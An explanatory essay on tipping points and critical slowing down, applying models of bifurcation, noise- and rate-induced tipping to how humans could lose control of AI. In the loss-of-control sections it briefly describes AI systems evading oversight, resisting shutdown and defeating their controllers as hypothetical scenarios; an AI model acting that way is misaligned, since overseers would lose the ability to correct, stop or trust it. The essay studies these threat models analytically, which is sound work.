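# Tipping without critical slowing down, and which kind of transition AI loss of control would be

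## What critical slowing down is and when it occurs

Critical slowing down occurs when a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its equilibrium loses stability. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it because it can come before tipping, a large, abrupt change in a system's state that is out of proportion to the change or disturbance that triggered it. Examples of tipping include a clear lake turning green with algae, a fishery collapsing, and a grassland becoming desert. If a lake recovers more and more slowly before it tips, good measurements could in principle reveal this, even without a model of how the lake works. But some systems tip without slowing down first. Random fluctuations or a single shock can push a system over a threshold, conditions may change too fast for it to follow, or the law that governs it may not be smooth.

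The difference matters for AI because researchers who think humans could lose control of AI systems describe the loss in different ways. The scenarios include a slow erosion of human oversight, AI capability that grows faster than people can adapt, an accident, and a deliberate attempt by an AI to take power. Only some of these resemble transitions preceded by critical slowing down.

### A ball in a well

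The state of a system is the quantity that might change abruptly, such as the amount of vegetation on a pasture. The condition is an outside influence on the state that usually changes slowly, such as the number of grazing animals. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays as long as the condition is fixed, and it is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system returns to a stable equilibrium, and the edge of the basin is the tipping threshold.

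*Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) uses a picture that has become standard in ecology. A ball, representing the state of a pasture, settles at the bottom of a valley, or well. More grazing makes the well shallower and flatter, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a push, and random nudges move it further from the bottom. Eventually the bottom of the well and the ridge beside it meet and disappear, and the ball rolls into another valley, which represents a pasture with hardly any plants. Mathematicians call this meeting a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. (A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's equilibria as a condition passes some level.) The plants return only once grazing falls below a second, lower threshold, so removing a few animals is not enough. Ecologists call this lag hysteresis.

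### The fold in numbers

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state and m the condition. For positive m there are two values of x at which nothing changes. The equilibrium at x = √m is stable. The one at x = −√m is unstable, and it is the tipping threshold: from any state above it the system moves to √m, and from any state below it x falls without limit, which stands for a jump to some other state that this equation leaves out. As m falls the two equilibria approach each other, and at m = 0 they meet and vanish.

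To find the recovery rate, suppose a disturbance has moved the system a distance y from its equilibrium, so that x = √m + y. Substituting gives dy/dt = −2√m·y − y². For small y the squared term is negligible, so the disturbance decays exponentially as y(t) = y(0)·exp(−2√m·t). The recovery rate is therefore 2√m, which falls to zero at the fold.

Nobody can give the Atlantic Ocean a measured push and time its return. Researchers rely instead on the disturbances that nature supplies, which they usually model as white noise, a stream of small independent random kicks. With noise of strength D the equation becomes dx = (m − x²)dt + √(2D)·dW, where dW stands for the kicks. Near the equilibrium this is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random kicks compete with a steady pull back to the middle. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives its statistics for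 a general system. For the fold they come to

variance = D/(2√m)

autocorrelation = exp(−2√m·Δt)

where the autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken a time Δt later (hence "lag-1"). Both rise as recovery slows. When the pull is weak, old kicks have not died away before new ones arrive, so the fluctuations grow and each measurement resembles the last.

| Condition m | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation at Δt = 0.1 |
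|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 D | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 1 | D | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 D | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 D | 0.98 |

The recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2 and the variance rises tenfold between the top and bottom rows. Statistics like these are generic early-warning signals, which an analyst can estimate from data without knowing the equation.

Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of m, much of its fall comes near the fold. When m has covered three quarters of the distance to the fold, the rate has only halved. The square of the rate is 4m, so it falls in a straight line if m falls steadily. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts extend that line to estimate whether tipping will come within a given period. It also lists ways the forecast can fail, for instance if the condition reverses direction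 or the system is still too far from the fold for the simple equation to hold. *Analysis and Predictability for Tipping Points with Leading-Order Nonlinear Terms* (2018) finds that at another type of bifurcation, the pitchfork, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance rather than its square root, so an analyst who assumes the wrong type will get the wrong date.

### Three conditions for the signal

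The calculation depends on three assumptions about the system, and Du Plessis and colleagues complain that users of the method do not always state them.

Critical slowing down requires a stable equilibrium that loses its stability smoothly. The rate 2√m comes from the slope of the equation at the equilibrium, and the argument depends on that slope shrinking gradually to zero. If a system has not yet settled, or has no equilibrium, there is no resting state against which to measure recovery.

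The derivation dropped y², so it holds only for small disturbances. How small they must be depends on how close the fold is. With D = 0.01 and m = 1, the typical fluctuation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.07 and the threshold is 2 units away, so the approximation is excellent. At m = 0.01, the formula gives a typical fluctuation of 0.22, which is larger than the 0.2 distance to the threshold. The formula is no longer valid there, and a real system with that much noise would very likely have tipped already.

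The condition also has to drift slowly compared with recovery, so that the system stays close to its moving equilibrium. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2012) quote a version of this requirement from the engineers Michael Thompson and Jan Sieber, in which the condition must drift much more slowly than the system's slowest mode of recovery, which in turn must be much slower than all its other modes. Ashwin and colleagues add that there is no prior reason to expect this of any given system. Because the recovery rate goes to zero at the fold, any steady drift breaks the requirement shortly before the fold, though a slower drift breaks it later.

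A system can meet all three conditions and still show no slowing down to an observer who measures the wrong variable. In a system with many variables, recovery slows mainly along one direction. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025) warn in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* that a variable picked in advance may miss that direction or even show the opposite trend. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) gives a small example of a fold in a system with a position and a velocity. As the system approaches the fold, the variance of the position grows without limit while the variance of the velocity stays constant.

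The data needed to detect slowing down may also be unavailable. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse of honeybee colonies. They asked separately whether the system can produce the signal, whether the available measurements can reveal it, and whether it predicts anything. Their colony models pass through a bifurcation with slowing down as the death rate of foraging bees rises. In simulated records of 10,000 days, more than 27 years, the indicators could all reach statistical significance, but detection needed longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Temperature records from real hives showed the expected trends, but these distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from the survivors rather poorly. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor,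 but not a strong one. This is one case, and hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, but it shows that a correct theory may not provide a useful warning.

### Five ways to tip

Ashwin and colleagues divided tipping into three kinds according to its cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slowly changing condition passes the level at which the equilibrium disappears or loses stability. The fold above is the usual example. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations carry the system over a threshold while its equilibrium is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, a stable equilibrium exists at every moment, but changing conditions move it faster than the system can follow. Above some critical rate, the system lags so far behind that it crosses the threshold.

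Later authors added shock-induced tipping, in which one large disturbance pushes the system into a different state. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026), an experimental study of a device in which heat and sound drive each other, treats it as the extreme case of rate-induced tipping, where the change is instantaneous and only its size determines whether the system tips.

A non-smooth transition requires an equation whose law of motion has a kink or jump. Thermostats, legal limits and on/off switches are everyday sources of kinks. An equilibrium that reaches a kink can vanish without first becoming less stable. According to *Dynamic tipping and cyclic folds, in a one-dimensional non-smooth dynamical system* (2023), this means slowing down can't be used to measure how close the system is to tipping.

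| Kind of tipping | What changes in the picture | Does slowing down come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation-induced | The well flattens until it disappears | Yes, under the three conditions above |
| Noise-induced | The well shakes, and the ball eventually hops out | Not necessarily |
| Shock-induced | One blow knocks the ball out | Not necessarily |
| Rate-induced | The well moves too fast for the ball | Not necessarily |
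| Non-smooth | The well loses its edge at once | Not necessarily |

Real cases mix the causes of tipping. A small fluctuation can tip a system whose stable state has weakened but not yet disappeared, as *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) points out, while strong noise can tip a system that is nowhere near a bifurcation. In the first case, the critical slowing down that accompanies the gradual loss of stability may be visible before noise tips the system. The difference between fast and slow forcing is also a matter of degree. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, finds that noise-induced and rate-induced tipping can hardly be strictly separated when the noise has a long memory, because a long run of pushes in one direction looks much like a trend.

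Rate-induced tipping can occur without critical slowing down because the well can move without changing shape. In the linear model that Ashwin and colleagues analyse, the recovery rate stays constant, so tests at each stage would show no slowing, yet the system still tips. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) raises the possibility that most tipping observed in nature is rate-induced, but leaves the question open.

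### Slowing down without tipping, and the reverse

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) depicts the field as three overlapping circles for abrupt shifts, bifurcations, and critical slowing down. None of the three guarantees either of the others.

Most of the successful experiments fall where all three circles overlap. Researchers have pushed laboratory yeast and cyanobacteria towards folds and recorded the expected signals. In a whole-lake experiment, they introduced a predator and used a neighbouring lake as a control. Boettiger and colleagues stress that the experimenters chose these systems because they already had good reason to expect a fold. Their success is little evidence about how a system with an unknown mechanism would behave.

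Some abrupt shifts come from a bifurcation but give no such warning. In one model of a prey population that fluctuates chaotically, heavier predation leads to sudden extinction, but the variance falls as the threshold approaches, so anyone watching for a rise would be falsely reassured. A shift can also come without warning when it spreads through space. In a landscape where both vegetation and bare soil can persist, a large enough bare patch starts to spread once stress passes a level called the Maxwell point. Weissmann and Shnerb (2015), in *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, simulated a landscape with the Maxwell point at a stress of about 222 and the fold at 250. If disturbances create large enough bare patches, they expect collapse near 222, where both states are still stable and there is no critical slowing down.

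Other abrupt shifts involve no bifurcation and are usually caused by a large outside force or a chance fluctuation. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen examined 25 sudden climate changes of the last ice age in ice-core records, found no slowing down before them, and concluded that internal noise was responsible. Others have since interpreted the evidence differently. The extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs is a good example of a mixed case. Boettiger and colleagues cite a suggestion that climate change had already put ecosystems under near-critical stress when the asteroid struck. If so, slowing down might have preceded the catastrophe but been unrelated to its trigger.

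Critical slowing down can also occur without an abrupt shift after it. Kéfi and colleagues showed this with a grazing model in which they varied one number, the amount of vegetation the land can support. At 10, the model has a fold and the vegetation collapses suddenly. At 5.2, the decline is steep but continuous. At 2, the vegetation thins out gradually as grazing increases, with no threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three versions, though less steeply in the gradual one, so an observer who saw only the rise could not have told a coming collapse from a smooth, reversible decline. Kéfi and colleagues interpret slowing down as a sign of growing sensitivity to disturbance, whatever comes next. That makes the signal useful, but it cannot identify the kind of transition ahead, and its absence does not prove that a system is safe.

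### What losing control of AI means

Loss of control here means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether because of an AI's action or their own dependence on AI. Official definitions differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, sets a higher bar, requiring that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The second definition is closer to tipping because it includes the difficulty of regaining control. An afternoon during which operators could not shut down a model would meet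 only the first definition.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people lose control because they adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes two sources of passive loss from the report's previous edition: unwarranted trust, and decisions that become too complex or too numerous for people to check. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. On that view, it is a mistake to look only for an AI that is taking over.

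The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that, in the passive form, small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems and eventually cross thresholds with wider effects. It calls this highly speculative and notes that methods for measuring such aggregate effects are lacking. Nobody has yet said what the fold's x and m would be here, let alone measured a recovery rate.

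Which kind of transition loss of control would be therefore depends on which of these models fits best, and that depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For a single AI system, the state might be how reliably its overseers can halt or correct it, which could change within hours. For a whole society, it might be the share of essential work that people could still direct or take back, which would normally change over years. The same event can look different at the two scales. If an AI system evades its monitors and its developer shuts it down a day later, oversight of that system has tipped, at least for that day. For society, the episode is a small disturbance, and one could measure how long normal oversight takes to recover.

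## The view that control erodes gradually until a bifurcation

On one view, humans lose control of AI through a long series of small losses, and the final event is minor compared with what came before. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. In the decisive route, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. In the accumulative route, disruptions from many AI systems weaken society's resilience over years, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. People usually discuss most of these disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social problems.

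Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and the distrust of the preceding years makes it harder to restore order. Kasirzadeh is writing about the collapse of civilisation, a wider subject than loss of control, but the institutions that fail in the example are also the ones people would use to direct or stop AI systems.

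*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of human influence, with no single moment at which it happens. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to listen to them. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that reason weakens, and so do explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice. Losses in one domain then cause losses in others, because economic power shapes both culture and politics. The end state is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

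Only Kasirzadeh posits a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues mention thresholds and tipping points only as a question for further research. Both accounts describe a society that gets worse at correcting its mistakes, so both suggest that recovery from mistakes should slow. Slower recovery could not show which account is right, because in the grazing model of Kéfi and colleagues, recovery slowed before a gradual decline as well as before a collapse.

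### Why recovery should slow

Oversight of AI already fails in small ways. For example, an agency relies on a faulty model, someone notices, and staff reverse the resulting decisions and change the procedure. Control persists because people correct these failures, so it is something like a stable equilibrium.

Those corrections require someone who knows enough to notice the error and someone with enough leverage over a firm or government to get it fixed. The case for erosion is that AI can reduce both the knowledge and the leverage while everyday results keep improving, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop. Each loss also makes the next one harder to reverse. For example, workers who no longer matter to production have less bargaining power to demand a say over AI.

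This is the view under which critical slowing down should appear. In the fold equation, the recovery rate and the distance from the equilibrium to the threshold both equal 2√m. As they shrink, recovery takes longer and a smaller push is enough to end control.

As control erodes, human oversight or skill would return more slowly after something goes wrong. One could time how long a hospital takes to get back to its usual error rate after its AI tools fail, or how long a regulator takes to resume proper checks after discovering that it had been approving an AI system's reports unread. If those times lengthened over the years for failures of similar size, that would be critical slowing down. Restarting the AI quickly would not count as recovery, because the restart time doesn't measure what the people can do.

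Kasirzadeh's own example fits this picture imperfectly. Under the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could be enough, but an attack on the power grids of three continents is a large one and might bring down a resilient society too. That part of the story looks more like shock-induced tipping. Kasirzadeh also leaves the mathematics aside, noting in footnotes that catastrophe theory, which covers folds, suits the subject but is too technical for the paper, and that early warning signals remain an open question.

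### Does the account leave out resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual scenarios include positive feedback that worsens the risk but no negative feedback to limit it. Societies have often fought back against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have used strikes and bargaining to contest the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. The United States, the European Union and China also have very different institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide erosion of control unlikely.

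The objection is a little overstated. Kasirzadeh describes a declining capacity for self-correction, and one of the paper's diagrams includes local recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues describe how feedback and course-correction weaken. Both accounts therefore imply that some capacity for correction existed to begin with. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

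Still, the gap matters for the mathematics, because with positive feedback alone there is no stable equilibrium, and so no recovery that could slow down. Anyone who expects critical slowing down before a loss of control therefore has to say what restores control now. Resistance by workers, voters and courts is an obvious candidate. If that resistance grows as AI spreads, recovery might get faster and the fold might never occur. Jedlička also raises the possibility that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off an abrupt social conflict. Such a conflict could disrupt society long before control had finished eroding.

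### Slowing down in a damaged drone

Engineering provides some evidence that a control loop slows down before it fails. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 flights of a four-propeller drone with blade damage of 0%, 10% or 15%. The drone's controller reads its sensors and adjusts the speed of each rotor to keep it on course. Blade damage causes vibrations that contaminate the sensor readings, and the filters that remove vibration also delay the readings. Either effect can make the controller amplify errors it should correct. At about 30% damage, the drone consistently flew off in an uncontrolled climb, and in demanding conditions this occasionally happened at 15%.

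The team calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds over a sliding window. The probability that a reading from a damaged drone would be higher than one from an undamaged drone was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In the flight the team illustrates, the drone with 10% damage followed almost the same path as the undamaged one, so its performance showed little sign of a problem.

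The two sets of readings overlap so much that even at 15% damage, roughly one comparison in four gives the wrong result. A single short reading would therefore be weak evidence. Interpreting a reading also requires a record of the same system in normal condition. If the system was already close to instability when that record was made, it may fail before any meaningful change appears. Autocorrelation does not show how close a system is to the threshold. It rose with damage in a second drone too, but that drone, flown by a human pilot with more damage-tolerant software, could still hover at 55% damage. The 247 flights covered damage only up to 15%, so they do not show how the signal behaves just before the usual point of failure.

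How far this applies to AI depends on how closely human oversight resembles a feedback loop. Some AI systems might have a strategy for defeating their controllers, which a drone does not. The choice of what to measure may carry over better. Van Beers and colleagues recommend variables at the point where the controller acts on the system, which is why they used rotor speeds. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be how often people intervene to correct the system and whether one intervention increasingly has to be followed by another. A baseline would be harder to get, since AI was already in wide use before anyone thought of recording how quickly oversight recovers.

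### A model with a minimum viable capability

Nobody has written down a comparable equation for human control of AI. The closest work models human skill under AI assistance. Skill matters for control because people who cannot do a piece of work will struggle to check it. But a threshold for skill is not a threshold for loss of control, because a society could become unable to stop an AI while its people are still experts, or keep the power to switch its machines off after forgetting how to do much of its work.

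Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, has the simplest of these models. It treats the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock that people maintain by using it:

dz/dt = η·s·z²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)·z

Here z is adaptive capacity, between 0 and 1, and s is the amount of exploratory work that people still do, such as diagnosing faults and testing ideas. The first term is rebuilding through practice, at rate η, and the second is loss through disuse, at rate ρ. AI assistance a reduces exploration, so s = s₀ − αa. The square on z reflects the assumption that capacity is easier to build where some already exists, because learners need mentors and established routines.

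With enough exploration, capacity has two equilibria above zero. The upper one is stable, and the lower one is the tipping threshold, which Battu calls a minimum viable capability. If capacity falls below this threshold, it decays towards zero even though the upper equilibrium still exists. As AI assistance increases, the two equilibria approach each other. With Battu's illustrative numbers (η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85, α = 0.6), they meet and vanish at a ≈ 0.583.

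Battu does not tabulate recovery times, but the slope of the equation at the upper equilibrium gives them. The recovery rate is 4s·z(2z − 1), and the recovery time is one divided by that. One unit of time is how long capacity would take to fall by about 63% if people stopped exploring.

| AI assistance | Stable capacity | Minimum viable capability | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
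| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 10 |

As assistance rises from zero to 0.5, capacity falls by only a quarter, while recovery time more than quadruples. Timing recoveries would therefore show a much larger change than testing people's capacity. Ordinary output could show even less, because AI keeps familiar work going while people's capacity to handle new problems declines.

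In the model, an AI outage is also an imperfect test of how quickly skill recovers under present conditions. During an outage, *a* falls to zero and people start practising again, so the speed at which they improve reflects conditions without AI. A better test would be an event that removes skill but leaves AI use unchanged, such as the sudden departure of experienced staff.

Battu gives a reason why people might knowingly drift towards the fold. Users gain the immediate benefit of AI assistance but only part of the future value of a capable population, so they adopt more assistance than is best for society. But an assistant that asks users for their own diagnosis before revealing an answer could increase exploration, which would make α negative and move the system away from the fold.

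The model's more alarming conclusion, that removing AI may fail to restore lost skill, applies with these numbers only once capacity has fallen below 0.05, the minimum viable capability without AI. This threshold depends on the assumption that rebuilding has increasing returns. If the exponent on z were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly. Battu's figures are illustrative, so a more realistic threshold could be higher or might not exist.

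### A fold in human reasoning and knowledge

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) builds on psychological models of ageing. It follows two abilities, fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge). Reasoning helps people learn, and what they know helps them reason. AI can strengthen or weaken either effect. Its influence follows an S-shaped curve that reaches half its maximum when machine capability equals human capability.

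The condition in this model is K₀, the part of machine capability that does not depend on human abilities, measured on a scale where 100 represents a well-educated adult. Suppose AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by at most 1.5 times its original size. As K₀ rises, people acquire less knowledge, which gives their reasoning less support. At K₀ = 11.98 the stable state and the threshold meet, and above that value no equilibrium with positive knowledge remains.

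Near that point, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance from the fold raised to the power 0.462, close to the exponent of 0.5 that the simple fold equation gives. This is the most explicit result so far connecting AI assistance with critical slowing down in human abilities.

This result depends on a strong assumption. At full strength, AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge by 1.5 times its original size, so reasoning reduces knowledge. If AI affects only this link, the model has a fold within its range only if the maximum weakening is at least 1.234 times the original contribution. Cancelling the benefit of reasoning would not be enough. If AI instead strengthens the link, both abilities can settle at higher levels than before.

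The same model can also lose stability without collapsing. If AI makes knowledge hinder reasoning and also reduces the damping of reasoning, knowledge and reasoning start to rise and fall in a repeating cycle, with a period of 31.5 years in one example. Recovery from disturbances slows before this change too, so the slowing would not tell an observer whether to expect cycles or a collapse. Jolakoski and colleagues caution that the slowing is still a theoretical prediction and not something to monitor in practice, since the model leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people.

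### A threshold that noise creates

A third model has the most quotable threshold. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow human capability H and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the work they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill relearn a little. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, and also when others delegate. For K below 1, there are two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and full delegation with almost no skill.

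In the equations, the skilled state loses its stability only at K = 1. When Park and colleagues simulated 100 individuals with random variation among them, capability declined earlier. Average capability stayed above 0.8 for K below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The drop is steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. With other parameter values, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92.

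They attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations, which carry individuals across the boundary while the skilled state is still stable. Tipping at 0.85 is therefore noise-induced, in a system that erosion has already weakened. Critical slowing down could still come first, because in the equations delegation falls back after a small disturbance at a rate of γ(1 − K). At K = 0.85, this is only 15% of the rate for an AI with no capability.

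In the simulations, interruptions in AI service preserved skill because they forced people to practise. With K at 0.9, average capability was 0.13 when the AI never failed and 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. In simulations that already included some AI failures, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Reaching 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient, took a requirement of 40%. If the model is right, regularly switching AI off to see how people cope would also help to keep them capable.

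### How far the data support the models

All three models assume that people lose skills they stop using, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Jolakoski and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better in mathematics practice, but later scored 17% below the control group in an exam without AI. Those who used a version with guardrails had no significant deficit. The harm therefore seems to depend on how people use AI, as Battu's model assumes.

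The evidence for a threshold is far weaker. Park and colleagues fitted their forgetting rate to four cases: school mathematics, the detection of growths during colonoscopy, navigation with GPS, and airline piloting. Each case had one measurement of decline and one unknown rate, so the equation was bound to fit. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of average capability, which is a rough substitute at best.

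Park and colleagues also fitted their model to international mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model explains about 95% of the variation across 102 data points. But they measured technology by internet adoption, and nearly all the data come from before people used generative AI. They say the evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

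Real AI systems are hard to place on the scale. Dividing a model's benchmark scores by those of human experts gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for several later models. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI passed the threshold years ago, but the researchers treat them as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate competence at real work. The prediction is also hard to check soon. At the forgetting rate they fitted for pilots, skill would take about 46 years to fall by two thirds even if pilots delegated everything.

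The other two models rely less on data. Battu's numbers are not estimates. Jolakoski and colleagues based their starting point on typical patterns of ageing, but they varied the effects of AI over a range instead of fitting them, and they know of no multi-year record that would allow a fit. The value 11.98 therefore depends on one set of assumptions. A long study of the kind Battu proposes would help most. It would give groups different histories of AI use, bring them to the same current level of use, and then test them on unfamiliar problems without AI. If the results showed that only current use mattered, there would be no reason to assume a stock of capacity that people can run down.

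### A fold that most measurements miss

Even if control does erode towards a fold, the slowing may not appear in the variables people monitor. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows this in a model of a predator that eats only adult prey. As the predator's death rate rises towards 0.553, the system approaches a fold at which the predator population collapses. The variance and autocorrelation of the predators and adult prey give no warning. Those of the young prey do, but only when random disturbances affect the young prey independently of the other groups. When disturbances affect only the adult prey, or all three groups in the same way, no group shows a warning.

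Recovery does slow at this fold, but only along one direction in the space of the three populations. That direction corresponds almost entirely to the number of young prey. Disturbances in other directions die away faster as the collapse approaches. An observer would therefore see the slowdown only by measuring the right variable after the right kind of disturbance. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the older fish.

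In the model of Park and colleagues, too, some recovery rates give no warning of a loss of stability. Near the fully skilled state, people who lose some skill but delegate nothing relearn it at the rate α(1 + ε), which does not depend on the AI's capability. If they instead delegate a little, the closer K is to 1, the longer they take to return to doing the work themselves. A test of how quickly people relearn a skill would therefore miss the approaching loss of stability, but a record of how long they keep relying on AI after a busy week could reveal it.

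An organisation could make the same mistake as the fish counters by measuring only its experienced staff, who learned their work before AI assistance and may perform steadily for years while trainees fail to reach the same level. It is only a guess that the slowing would appear among trainees. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that predicting whether a warning will appear requires detailed knowledge of a system's structure, and nobody has that knowledge of human control over AI.

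### How slow the erosion would have to be

Critical slowing down also requires conditions to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. The three models meet this requirement automatically, because each finds its threshold by holding AI capability or assistance constant and calculating where human abilities would settle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that AI capability grows, perhaps faster than societies can adapt, and expect this to hasten dependence.

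The mismatch could be large. Jolakoski and colleagues chose their parameters so that human abilities take 20 to 60 years to settle after a disturbance, even without AI. On the scale of Park and colleagues, AI capability rose from 0.57 to 0.86 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a single model generation. An institution that recovers from a failure within days or weeks might still keep up with such changes, and observers might see its recovery slow down. But abilities that take decades to settle would lag behind an equilibrium that had already moved or disappeared, and nobody would have time to measure recovery at each stage.

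## The view that AI capability outruns human adaptation

Some people think this mismatch in speed is the main danger. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capability so that efforts to prevent risks have time to keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

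Control could fail even if regulators, auditors and safety researchers were all getting better at their work, because AI could improve faster. This fits rate-induced tipping. In the University of Exeter's *Tipping points can be triggered unexpectedly by dangerous rates of change*, the mathematician Sebastian Wieczorek describes such tipping as "failure to adapt to changing external conditions".

### How a system falls behind

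In the ball-and-well picture, the well now slides sideways without changing shape. The ball rolls after it but lags behind. The faster the well moves, the higher the ball rides up its side, and if the ball reaches the rim, it falls out.

The linear model of Ashwin and colleagues puts numbers on this. Let r be the speed at which the equilibrium moves, k the recovery rate, and y the distance by which the system trails. Then

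dy/dt = r − k·y

The moving equilibrium adds to the lag at the rate r, and recovery removes it at the rate k·y. The lag stops growing when the two are equal, which gives

lag = r/k

If the threshold lies a distance R from the equilibrium, the system tips when r/k exceeds R, so the critical rate is k·R. A system with a recovery rate k of 2 per year and a threshold 1 unit away tips if its equilibrium moves faster than 2 units a year. At 1 unit a year, the system trails its equilibrium by half a unit and is safe.

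A small extra push still dies away at the rate k, so there is no critical slowing down.

The lag reaches about 63% of its final size after one recovery time (1/k) and 95% after three, so a short burst of fast change may end before the lag becomes dangerous. Ashwin and colleagues show that when the speed varies, a system with one variable is safe as long as the highest speed so far, divided by k, stays below R.

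The total size of the change also matters. In *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) describe a test for whether a change is large enough to cause tipping. Suppose conditions jumped instantly from their present level to their final one. If the system's present state would then lie outside the basin of attraction of its own equilibrium, some speed of change will tip it. In the examples they study, which include an ocean current and a power grid, no speed of change seems to tip the system if its present state would still lie inside the basin.

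### The compost bomb

The best-known example is the compost-bomb instability in peat. Microbes that feed on peat give off heat, and they work faster when they are warm. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) traces the idea to Luke and Cox, who named it. In their simple soil model, warming faster than a critical rate sets off a brief, explosive release of carbon.

At any fixed air temperature, the soil in the model has a stable state. If the air is warmer, the microbes eat faster, but the stock of peat then shrinks until losses match the supply of new plant material. Slow warming gives the stock time to shrink, so the soil never produces much more heat than it can shed. When the air warms quickly, the microbes speed up before the stock has shrunk much. They give off heat faster than it can escape, the extra heat speeds them up further, and the soil temperature rises sharply.

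A scientist who tested this soil at a series of fixed temperatures, letting it settle at each one, would find it stable every time. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, note that the stable state at each temperature is global, meaning the soil would return to it from any starting point. So the soil does eventually cool down again, but a temporary departure from equilibrium can still do lasting damage, because by then the carbon is in the atmosphere.

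*Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* uses a more realistic description of how microbes respond to heat. In this model, the soil can move to a long-lasting hot state, which the paper links to fires that smoulder underground. Realistic scenarios of global warming and summer heatwaves are fast enough to cause this shift in the model.
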